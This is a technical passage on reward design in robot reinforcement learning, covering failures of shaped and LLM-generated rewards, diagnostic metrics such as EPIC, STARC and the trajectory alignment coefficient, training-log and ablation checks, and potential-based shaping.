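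When F is measured also matters. Ma and colleagues scored each training run by the best of ten checkpoints, so a policy that learned a skill and then lost it could score as high as one that kept it. In *RHyVE*, for example, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a reward close to the task itself to train a robot arm to open a cabinet. Its score peaked at 0.215 on average and ended at 0.022. Starting with a dense reward and switching early to the task-like one gave a peak of 0.389 and a final score of 0.163. Keeping the dense reward twice as long before switching gave 0.233 and 0.089.

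Wu and colleagues also copied partly trained policies, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compared the results. While the policy was weak, the ranking was unstable or the dense reward came first. Later in training, another reward consistently ranked first. A designer who compares rewards after short training runs may therefore pick one that helps the policy at the start but hinders it later.

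### Generated rewards that lower success

Papers on automated reward design mostly report the best reward a search found, but the few results they give for other candidates suggest that failure is common. In Chang and colleagues' search on a two-handed lifting task, the first round of rewards produced no successes. On a task with a pen, the best of 16 candidates led to a 39% success rate, and the best of 80 candidates led to 90%. *Text2Touch* (2025) used generated rewards to train a robot hand with touch sensors to rotate objects, and found that many of the rewards never got the policy to complete the task. The best ones beat the human-written rewards and worked on a real robot hand. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that the average candidate fails.

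Refining the rewards a language model writes helps a lot. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) reports that unrefined rewards usually led to lower success than its refined ones, and its method raised success at picking up a cube from 28.6% to 86.2%. But each candidate reward still requires training a policy. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search as a tree, lists this training as its main limitation.

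These results mostly compare one dense reward with another, so they don't show whether the added terms did worse than none. *LEACL* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses a language model to split a long manipulation task into subtasks, and rewards the arm only for completing them. It did significantly better than a method with dense shaping rewards on four of five tasks. The paper attributes this to heavy shaping making the arm pursue intermediate progress and neglect the task. However, the two methods differ in other ways, and sparse rewards alone were not enough, since *LEACL* failed on nearly every task without its curriculum of subtasks.

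A clearer conflict arose for RDA when a humanoid had to catch a basketball and throw it into a basket. The reward for catching consistently discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw, much as the grasping reward kept the brick-stacking arm from letting go.

### A warning for rewards that pile up

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at why generated rewards fail. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for grid worlds and trained agents with PPO. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found three types of failure:

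- **Reward flooding:** a small reward at every step adds up to more than the task is worth. One reward paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.
- **Misread interfaces:** the code confuses the numbers that stand for actions, or reads data that the simulator doesn't supply.
- **Weak shaping:** the added terms are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and hard to tell apart from a failure of the learning algorithm.

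Wang and colleagues added an automatic warning for the flooding pattern. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the warning appears if the mean reward per episode, including the added terms, is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 0.2. With a reward of 0.02 per step forward, 26 steps exceed the 0.5 limit. The language model then receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and revises the reward up to three times before the full training run.

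| Task | Task reward only | One generated reward | Revised reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey, 5×5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The robot studies leave open how a generated reward affects an agent that can already learn from the task reward. In the last three rows, the generated reward lowered the agent's success rate, and revising the reward recovered only part of the loss on LavaGap and FourRooms. The hand-written reward also lowered the success rate on FourRooms. Each figure averages ten runs, so the drop on the small DoorKey grid may come from one or two bad rewards, but the drops on LavaGap and FourRooms look too large for chance to explain easily.

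The gains in the first two rows are large, but the warning accounts for only part of them. Wang and colleagues tried several approaches without it.

| What the language model received | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, a list of common failures and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and the list, without warnings | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| No feedback; best of three separate rewards | 92.3% | 60.1% |

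The list of common failures accounted for much of the improvement, at least on KeyCorridor. Ten runs were too few to establish that adding the warnings to the list helped, or that revising the reward worked better than picking the best of three. In a stricter test, the model had a full description of the interface and the list of failures from the start. Revision then lowered Haiku's success on KeyCorridor from 52.1% to 46.5%. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between the first and the revised reward was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

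The warning can even make results worse. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. One of the revised DoorKey rewards shows how a false alarm could arise. It gave 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, so an agent that has learned both steps but seldom reaches the goal collects about 1 per episode with a success rate below 0.2. The warning then appears although the agent has learned two of the three steps, and the language model may remove the terms that helped it learn them.

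The limit of 0.5 also makes sense only relative to the size of the task reward. It would be of little use with the Shadow Hand's bonus of 250. Simulated runners have no success measure, so their recorded success rate was always zero, while their mean reward was around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful terms. A one-legged hopper trained this way reached a return of 525, compared with 882 when trained on the standard reward for the same number of episodes.

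Besides these runners, the only robots in the study were two simulated arms that reached for a point without grasping or moving anything. On the simpler arm, one generated reward raised success from 65.0% to 77.0%, and revised rewards reached 73.7%. On the other arm, no method exceeded 13% success. Better rewards may also matter less on such tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards, with five random seeds for each, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on DoorKey but only 19% of the variation in performance on the simpler arm.

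## Detecting a loss of task performance

A designer can find some faults in a reward with simple arithmetic, but others only after dozens of training runs. The quick checks should come first, since a reward that fails one of them isn't worth training on.

### Returns worked out by hand

The quickest check is to list a few behaviours, such as standing still, hovering and finishing the task, and calculate the return of each. Suppose an arm has 100 steps to open a cabinet. It earns nothing at its starting position, 0.05 per step on the way to the handle and 0.1 per step at the handle. It loses 0.02 for each step on which it moves. Opening the cabinet earns 5 and ends the episode. Reaching the handle takes 20 steps, and opening the cabinet takes another 30.

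| Behaviour | Return, undiscounted | Return, discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Hover at the handle | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Open the cabinet | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Hovering has the highest return without discounting, but opening the cabinet has a slightly higher return with a discount factor of 0.99. The designer therefore has to compare returns using the same discount factor as the algorithm.

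With a discount factor of 0.99, this reward passes the check only because the table leaves out an arm that hovers for 50 steps and then opens the cabinet in the last 30. That arm has a discounted return of 6.7, more than any of the three behaviours in the table. Hand-written behaviours can't reveal a trick that the designer hasn't thought of, such as flipping a brick over instead of stacking it.

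Knox and colleagues also recommend checking how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a car's return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These returns rank the outcomes sensibly, but a trip with a 10% chance of a crash still has an expected return of 4, which is better than parking. The expected returns of driving and parking are equal when the chance of a crash is one in six, and few owners would accept a risk near that. A designer can do the same calculation for a robot arm that might drop a glass.

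Reading the list of reward terms takes only a few more minutes. Knox and colleagues suggest looking for outcomes that no term measures and outcomes that two terms measure. They treat these as warnings, whereas a reward that ranks behaviours in the wrong order is definitely faulty.

### The distance between two rewards

Before training, a designer can also compare the full reward with the task reward alone. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by ten or adding a potential-based shaping term changes the numbers but not which policy is best.

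Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a metric that ignores both changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has two steps:

1. Remove any potential-based shaping from each reward R. For a step from state s to state s′ with action a, the adjusted reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

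where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random, independently of one another.

2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and convert it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

One test compared sparse and shaped rewards, with and without a penalty on acceleration, for moving a point along a line towards a target. The EPIC distance between rewards that differed only in shaping was below 0.001, while two simpler metrics gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58. A rough EPIC estimate took 17 seconds to compute.

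EPIC can also find faults that don't show in a trained policy. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a grid with a cliff. If the agent never slips, both rewards have the same best path, so they would look equivalent in training. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, because the best paths differ once the agent can slip.

The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which steps the designer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage that equals the true reward almost everywhere but is higher near a false goal, on the far side of a wall, than at the real goal. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward itself. Yet the EPIC distance was only 0.017 with steps from a random policy and 0.00005 with steps from an expert, because neither policy goes near the false goal. Only a mixture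 of the two policies visited it often enough to raise the distance, to 0.397.

A small EPIC distance limits how much return the designer can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the distance times the typical size of the reward per step. For a distance of 0.1, the limit is therefore at least 160 times the typical reward, but collecting the typical reward at every step forever gives a discounted return of only 100 times that reward.

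Another difficulty for robots is that the first step of EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on jumps that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for these jumps because its training data didn't include them. A hand-written jerk penalty is well defined on them, but it would penalize a random jump between two joint velocities far more than any real movement.

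Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid such jumps by using the environment's own dynamics. They pick a fixed policy π, for example a random one, and compute its expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state under the reward R. The adjusted reward is then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where S′ is now a state that the robot can actually reach from s with action a. Dividing each adjusted reward by its overall size and measuring how far apart the results are gives the STARC distance. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

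The STARC distance between two rewards bounds the possible loss from above and below. When the distance is small, optimising one reward loses little performance under the other, and when it is large, there is a pair of policies for which following the wrong reward loses a lot. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no metric can give the second guarantee for every environment at once, but STARC can give it because it measures distance within a single environment.

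Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss of performance, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. They also tried STARC on Reacher, a simulated arm with a two-dimensional action, where they had to use samples to estimate the distance.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Correct distance |
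|---|---|---|
| True reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, lesser target | 1.26 | unknown |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 would mistake a harmless change for a serious one. On a real arm with more joints, STARC is therefore better suited to ranking several candidate rewards than to approving one.

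Both metrics also don't measure how easily a robot can learn from a reward. The distance between a sparse reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping is zero, yet an arm may learn the task with one but not the other. And if the designer wants gentle motion for its own sake, some distance from the task reward is intended.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 metric, the trajectory alignment coefficient, needs no true reward. Someone who knows the task watches pairs of recorded attempts and says which is better. The designer then computes the return of each attempt and counts how often the two orders agree:

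$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in return, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1.

In the toy example with the car, most people would rank a safe trip first, then staying parked, then a trip with a 10% chance of a crash, and a certain crash last. The reward reverses the middle two, which is one disagreement in six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That pair matters most because it determines whether a cautious car ever leaves its parking space. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a reward with one serious mistake can be worse than a reward with several trivial ones and still score higher.

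The choice of attempts matters here as much as the choice of steps does for EPIC. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied attempts, such as those from policies partly trained on different rewards. In Booth and colleagues' grid world with food and water, scores from 12 attempts correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. Twelve may not be enough for a robot arm, which can fail in many more ways than an agent in that grid.

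Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for that grid world. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the attempts were ranked by task score rather than by a person, and the comparison doesn't count the time a person would need to rank them.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All saw the returns of 15 pairs of attempts and which of each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. With the final rewards from these six, the lander landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes, compared with 20% for the other five. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The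 reported standard error implies that, of the five without the coefficient, one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it saved little work.

### Logs during training

Once training starts, the most useful habit is to plot the success rate and every reward term separately. Lee recommends tracking violations and the reasons why episodes end as well. Suppose the logs for an arm that opens a cabinet look like this, with 10 for success:

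| Training steps | Success rate | Reward for success | Reward for closeness | Effort penalty | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60% | 6.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 million | 45% | 4.5 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 million | 20% | 2.0 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 8.5 |

The total return rises by 70% while the success rate falls by two thirds. The separate columns show that the arm collects more reward for closeness and exerts less effort, so it is probably hovering at the handle. If only the effort penalty had shrunk, the arm would more likely be stopping before it reached the handle. A rising share of episodes ending at the time limit would be consistent with either explanation. The log shows when the decline began, so the designer can return to the policy from step 1 million.

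*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise recommends logging real task measures separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. The automatic warning described earlier compares reward with success by a fixed rule.

Separate logs help less when the robot never succeeds. The success rate stays at zero, and the designer can't tell from it whether a penalty is too heavy or the task is too hard to complete by chance.

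### Correlation between return and success

A designer can also run a batch of test episodes and compute the correlation between return and success. A Stanford course project did this for two Fetch tasks. One was sliding a puck to a target, and the other was picking up an object and placing it. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, and SAC trained each policy for up to 500,000 steps.

| Task and training | Correlation | Success rate |
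|---|---|---|
| Slide, first reward | 0.28 | 14% |
| Slide, refined reward | 0.87 | 64% |
| Pick and place, refined reward | 0.96 | 52% |
| Pick and place, with physical penalties | 0.99 | 3% |
| Pick and place, held close to a reference policy | 0.72 | 93% |

On the sliding task, the correlation was a useful warning sign. The first reward was the negative distance to the target minus 0.01 times the magnitude of the action. It had no bonus for success, so a puck that stopped just outside the target earned almost as much as one that stopped inside it. Refining the reward raised both the correlation and the success rate.

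A reward can rank episodes correctly and still be too hard to learn from. On pick-and-place, return correlated almost perfectly with success even though the policy almost never succeeded. The students had added penalties for large actions, jerk, drops and similar faults. The few successful episodes still had higher returns than the failures, but the arm moved too cautiously to grasp the object, so it had few successes to learn from. Cutting the penalties to a tenth raised the success rate to 27%, still well below the 52% reached without them.

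On this task, the policy with the highest success rate, 93%, had the lowest correlation of the three, and a designer who chose the policy with the highest correlation would have picked the worst one.

With a 3% success rate over 100 test episodes, the correlation of 0.99 probably depends on only three successes. It also describes only one policy's behavior, so it can show that success earns more reward than failure, but not whether standing still earns more than trying and usually failing. The correlation can't be computed if the policy never succeeds, and on the sliding task it never did once the students made the penalties ten times heavier.

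The project covers two simulated tasks, apparently with one training run per setting, so the exact figures deserve little weight. However, the gap between 0.99 and 3% is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

### Sweeping a weight

The most direct test of an auxiliary term is to train policies at several weights, starting from zero, and plot the success rate against the weight. The workable range isn't known in advance, so the first weights should be far apart, such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy trained at zero is the baseline, and if its success rate is already poor, the term isn't the main problem.

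Testing six weights with five random seeds each takes 30 training runs. At 35 minutes per run, the training time for the Shadow Hand's cube task, this takes 17.5 hours on one processor. Five runs per weight can reliably detect only large effects. If the success rates of runs with the same weight have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average success rates of two weights have to differ by about 15 points for five runs each to separate them reliably. Detecting whether a jerk penalty lowers the success rate by two points takes hundreds of runs per weight.

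Some rewards are not sensitive to moderate changes in their weights. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same weights for every manipulation task: 1 for success, 0.1 each for reaching and for distance to the goal, and between 0.0001 and 0.01 for penalties on actions, changes of action and speed. Moderate changes to these weights made little difference, and training from a wide variety of starting positions mattered most. However, the penalties were small to begin with, and testing moderate changes doesn't show how a weight 100 times larger would affect performance.

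The results of a sweep also apply only to the policies that the algorithm found at the time. More capable agents can fail abruptly where weaker ones did not, so a designer who moves to a larger network or a longer training run should repeat the sweep.

### Removing terms one at a time

Sweeping every weight in a reward with a dozen terms takes too much compute, so the usual substitute is to remove each term in turn and retrain. In *FastGrasp* (2026), a mobile robot with a dexterous hand grasped objects in 50.1% of attempts with the full reward. Without the penalty on changes of action, the success rate was 48.8%, so the penalty did not measurably reduce success. Removing any one of six guidance terms reduced the success rate to zero.

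Removing a penalty can lower the success rate. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated robot to roll an injured person over, then retrained it without each reward term in turn and tested it on five body models. Without the smoothness penalty, the robot completed the task less often. Without the force penalty, it earned more reward but used far more force. The force penalty therefore looks harmful if judged by reward, even though it is meant to protect the patient.

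Removing reward terms one at a time can miss a problem that two terms cause together. Suppose lifting a cube earns a reward of 10, but the movement incurs an effort penalty of 12 and a jerk penalty of 12. The lift returns −14 with both penalties and −2 with either one alone. Standing still returns 0, so the arm stands still in all three cases, and each penalty looks harmless when the designer removes it alone. The arm lifts the cube only when the designer removes both.

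*FlowDPG* (2026) removed two guidance terms, separately and together, on a real robot that opens, handles and puts away a small case. Without the reward for progress within a stage, the robot completed the whole sequence in 80% of attempts, and without the bonus for completing a stage, it did so in 76%. With neither, it succeeded in 60%, which was worse than its policy before reinforcement learning. It also failed differently, often skipping the middle of the job and putting the case away unopened, because a closed case looks much the same before and after the job and the remaining reward didn't distinguish the two.

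If removing a term raises the success rate, the term may have been blocking learning, as it was when the arm had to pull a cube with a tool, or its weight may be too high. Scoring the policies trained with and without the term under the full reward helps to show which explanation is right.

Tests on trained policies can all miss an error in the reward, which Gleave and colleagues illustrate with three outcomes. Suppose the designer prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot produces A in every test, so the tests don't reveal the error. If A later becomes impossible, for example because a cabinet is locked, the robot produces C, the outcome the designer likes least.

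### When the measurement is wrong

All of these checks assume that the success rate and the other logged figures are correct. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes several cases in which these figures were wrong or left out the problem. Bora trained a simulated humanoid with PPO for 13,500 iterations on a laptop. The cases come from one author's single training lineage, with one random seed, so they can show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

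The robot earned a reward of $\exp(-v^2/0.25)$ for standing still on command, where v is its speed in metres per second. This curve is nearly flat around zero speed, so drifting at 0.05 metres per second lowers the reward by only 1%, and drifting at 0.2 still earns 85% of it. If stepping slightly forward makes balancing even a little easier, drifting earns more total reward than standing still. The robot crept forward whenever it was told to stand, yet its reward for following commands stayed high throughout. Adding a penalty proportional to speed, with a weight of 1.5, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

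Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation because its settings came from a different robot, which left no reward term covering that joint. The waist then turned to its limit of 45 degrees and stayed there on every step. Every logged figure looked better than for the corrected policy, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of episodes against 5.3%. Some of the extra reward may come from the missing penalty itself. But a designer who removed terms one at a time and compared falls would have concluded that the waist penalty was harmful. Finding the fault requires plotting the joint angle or watching the robot.

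**An average that hides a miss.** In a later stage, the robot had to copy a motion in which it lifts one leg. The program made the motion larger whenever the average tracking error was below 0.25 radians. The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, and the program raised the difficulty seven times without once refusing. In fact the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. The average ran over ten joints and the whole motion, and the hip was wrong for about 30% of it. The miss therefore added only

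$$\frac{0.3 \times 1.03}{10} \approx 0.03 \text{ radians}$$

to the average. By the same sum, a single joint would have to miss by more than a full turn to exceed the threshold. Counting falls didn't help, since a robot that never lifts a foot rarely falls. Bora recommends using the largest error instead of the average, and checking that the lifted foot really carries no weight.

**Apparent success from exploration noise.** During training, the robot's foot appeared to reach 61% to 69% of its target height, but it never left the ground when the exploration noise was switched off. The noise moved the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised its centre while it still carried more than half the robot's weight. More training episodes would only have given a more precise measurement of the noise's effect. The error can be avoided by testing the policy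 without noise and counting the foot as lifted only when it presses on the ground with less than 1 newton.

A test can give misleading results if it disturbs every robot at the same point in its motion. Bora pushed a batch of walking robots that had all started at the same moment, so each push hit them at the same point in their stride. A sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%, because the weaker push happened to come when they were easier to knock over. When Bora spread the pushes randomly over one second, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47%. Tests of an arm that repeats a motion, such as turning a cube in its hand, could have the same problem.

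## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

One family of shaping terms can't make the wrong behaviour optimal, however large its weight. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build them. The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, which might measure how close the gripper is to the handle. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the task reward plus

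$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor that the algorithm uses. The robot earns reward for reaching a better state and gives it back when it leaves.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of shaping term guarantees this when the designer knows nothing about the task reward or how the environment responds to actions.

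### Why the term cancels

The proof of the first half adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps. Each potential in the middle of the episode appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that start therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same. In a task that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded.

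Under the converse, other terms can still be harmless in some tasks. A reward of 0.1 per step doesn't change the best policy if every attempt lasts exactly 100 steps, but it gives the robot a reason to delay if success ends the attempt early. A designer can use this reward safely if they know that attempts have a fixed length, but they can't tell that it is safe from the formula alone.

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to reward terms that lack the potential form. The reward that made the bicycle go in circles also lacks this form.

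### The hovering arm again

The arm that received 0.9 for every step near the goal earned 27 by hovering there for 30 steps, but only 5 by finishing. Suppose the designer instead assigns a potential of 0.9 to being near the goal and zero to the starting position and the end of the episode. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows.

| Behaviour | Arriving near the goal | Each step spent there | Last step | Total |
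|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover until time runs out | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Finish the task | 0.9 | 0 | 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 | 5 |

Hovering now adds no reward, and finishing earns 5 more than hovering, as it would without shaping. The arm still gets an early reward for approaching the goal, which is the reason for shaping.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must end at zero even when a time limit cuts an episode short. Suppose the program sets the potential to zero after a success but leaves it at 0.9 when time runs out. The hovering arm then keeps its 0.9. With a success reward of 5, this doesn't change the best policy, but with a success reward of 0.5 the arm would do better to hover.

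The one exception is when an algorithm adds an estimate of later rewards at a time limit that isn't part of the task, as Lee recommends. That estimate already includes giving back the potential, so the program should leave the potential at its normal value there.

### From an unchanged optimum to a trained robot

The theorem invites a short argument that this kind of shaping is harmless:

1. The shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged.
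2. The algorithm finds the best policy.
3. The robot therefore loses nothing from the shaping.

The first premise holds if the program handles the end of the episode correctly. The second is often false in robotics, as it was for the arm that never learned to pull a cube with a tool. We can't tell from a proof about the best policy what a neural network will learn in a limited number of steps.

Q-values are a program's estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that, in a simple case, a program that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Shaping therefore works like a set of first guesses, which can help or hinder learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in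 Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming that this equivalence carries over to neural networks.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much the starting Q-values matter. Their agent had to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares, and the potential of each square was the best return obtainable from it. This is the most informative potential possible, because the best action then earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less. The agent learned the route quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

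Both failures come from the initial Q-values. If they all start at 1, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps switching to actions it has tried less. If they all start at −1, almost any action looks better after a try, so the agent keeps repeating whatever it happened to do first.

### Shifting the potential

Müller and Kudenko suggest correcting such a mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. This leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the individual rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, lowering the potential by 100 raises the reward for the last step of the episode by 100 and the reward for every other step by 1.

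They tried different shifts with DQN, an algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses 1 per step until it succeeds. Raising the rewards by 1 gave the best policies. The car also learned the task with no shift, but didn't learn it reliably with any other shift they tried. In Cart Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, every shift that raised the rewards left performance close to zero.

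The extra reward at the end probably explains the difference. Mountain Car episodes end before the time limit only when the car succeeds, while Cart Pole episodes end early on failure, when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. Over a whole episode, the shift still adds the same amount for every policy, but an untrained network gets a large immediate reward for failing and has no good estimate yet of the value of balancing. Similarly, in a grid task with a reward of −1 per step, some runs got stuck returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out, even with the theoretically recommended shift.

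Discounting causes a further difficulty for slow movements. Suppose an arm's potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 150 steps, or about 0.0067 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping reward for one step is

$$0.99\,(\Phi + 0.0067) - \Phi \approx 0.0066 - 0.01\,\Phi$$

The reward for steady progress turns negative once the potential passes 0.66, which covers the last third of the way. Standing still there earns even less, so progress is still the better action. But an algorithm whose estimates start at zero will at first rate progress below actions it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using a potential that grows exponentially, so small improvements near the goal earn a larger reward.

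### A running humanoid

The best test on a realistic robot comes from Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They used PPO to train a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward encouraged matching the command and penalised torque, abrupt actions and falls. They then added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, and another added them in potential form.

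The potential form sped up learning only slightly. Over ten runs per version, it ended with a slightly higher basic reward than training without shaping, while the direct form ended slightly lower. The potential form's runs also differed less from one another. With the basic reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell when turning. Both kinds of shaping corrected this.

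The clearest advantage of the potential form was that it was easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. The weight made little difference in potential form, but when a term was added directly with a large weight, the robot gave up basic reward to satisfy it. The term for keeping the body upright did the most harm, because a running robot has to lean and sway.

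However, Jeon and colleagues didn't use the exact formula. They found training unstable with the discount in the shaping term, so they paid the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This gives up the guarantee, but not by much:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in square brackets can't change the best policy. The remainder is a direct reward with 1% of the weight, because the discount factor was 0.99. The height term had a weight of 2 in direct form and 1 in potential form, so the remainder was 200 times weaker than the direct term. At ten times the normal potential weight, the remainder was still 20 times weaker, which helps explain why changing the weight had so little effect.

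The humanoid results support using potential-based shaping for guidance, but mainly because it is hard to get badly wrong. They don't show that it makes a hard task learnable, since the humanoid already had a dense reward. Lee, Hong and Agrawal found this shaping no better than the task reward alone across their 29 simulated tasks, and Bahrpeyma, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found settings in which it substantially impaired performance. The argument that potential-based shaping is harmless therefore shows only that it can't make hovering or circling optimal. It can still slow learning down.

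### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the robot learns, for example by retraining the model that supplies it. The sum still cancels if the program uses the version in force when the robot left the old state and the version in force when it reached the new one:

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Suppose an arm stays in one position while an update raises that position's potential from 0.5 to 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the arm receives a shaping reward of 0.29 for holding still. When it moves on, the shaping reward subtracts 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the gain doesn't last.

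Stored experience makes this harder. Algorithms such as SAC reuse old steps many times, and Bahrpeyma compares several ways of handling their rewards:

- If the program updates only the potential of the new state, every stored step in which the arm held still may earn 0.29, and nothing takes the reward back. The guarantee no longer applies.
- If it updates both potentials, each stored step earns −0.008, which is correct for the current potential. But the rewards change again at the next update, so the critic has to learn moving targets.
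- If it stores both original potentials, the rewards stay faithful to what the robot received at the time. A batch of stored steps then mixes rewards from different versions of the potential, so the targets are still inconsistent.

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works best. PPO avoids the storage problem because it discards old steps, although its critic still has to adjust when the potential changes. The simplest precaution is to update the potential rarely and clear the stored steps each time, though this discards some useful experience.

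### Why effort and smoothness don't fit

The potential form suits reward terms that are only a means to success. It doesn't suit behavioural terms, such as an effort penalty, because the designer wants those to change the best policy. Without an effort penalty, the best policy may well be jerky and wasteful, and a penalty in potential form would leave that policy optimal.

The potential depends only on the state, so it can't measure effort, which also depends on the action. If an arm can get from one position to another with a gentle push or by straining two motors against each other, the formula gives the same reward in both cases.

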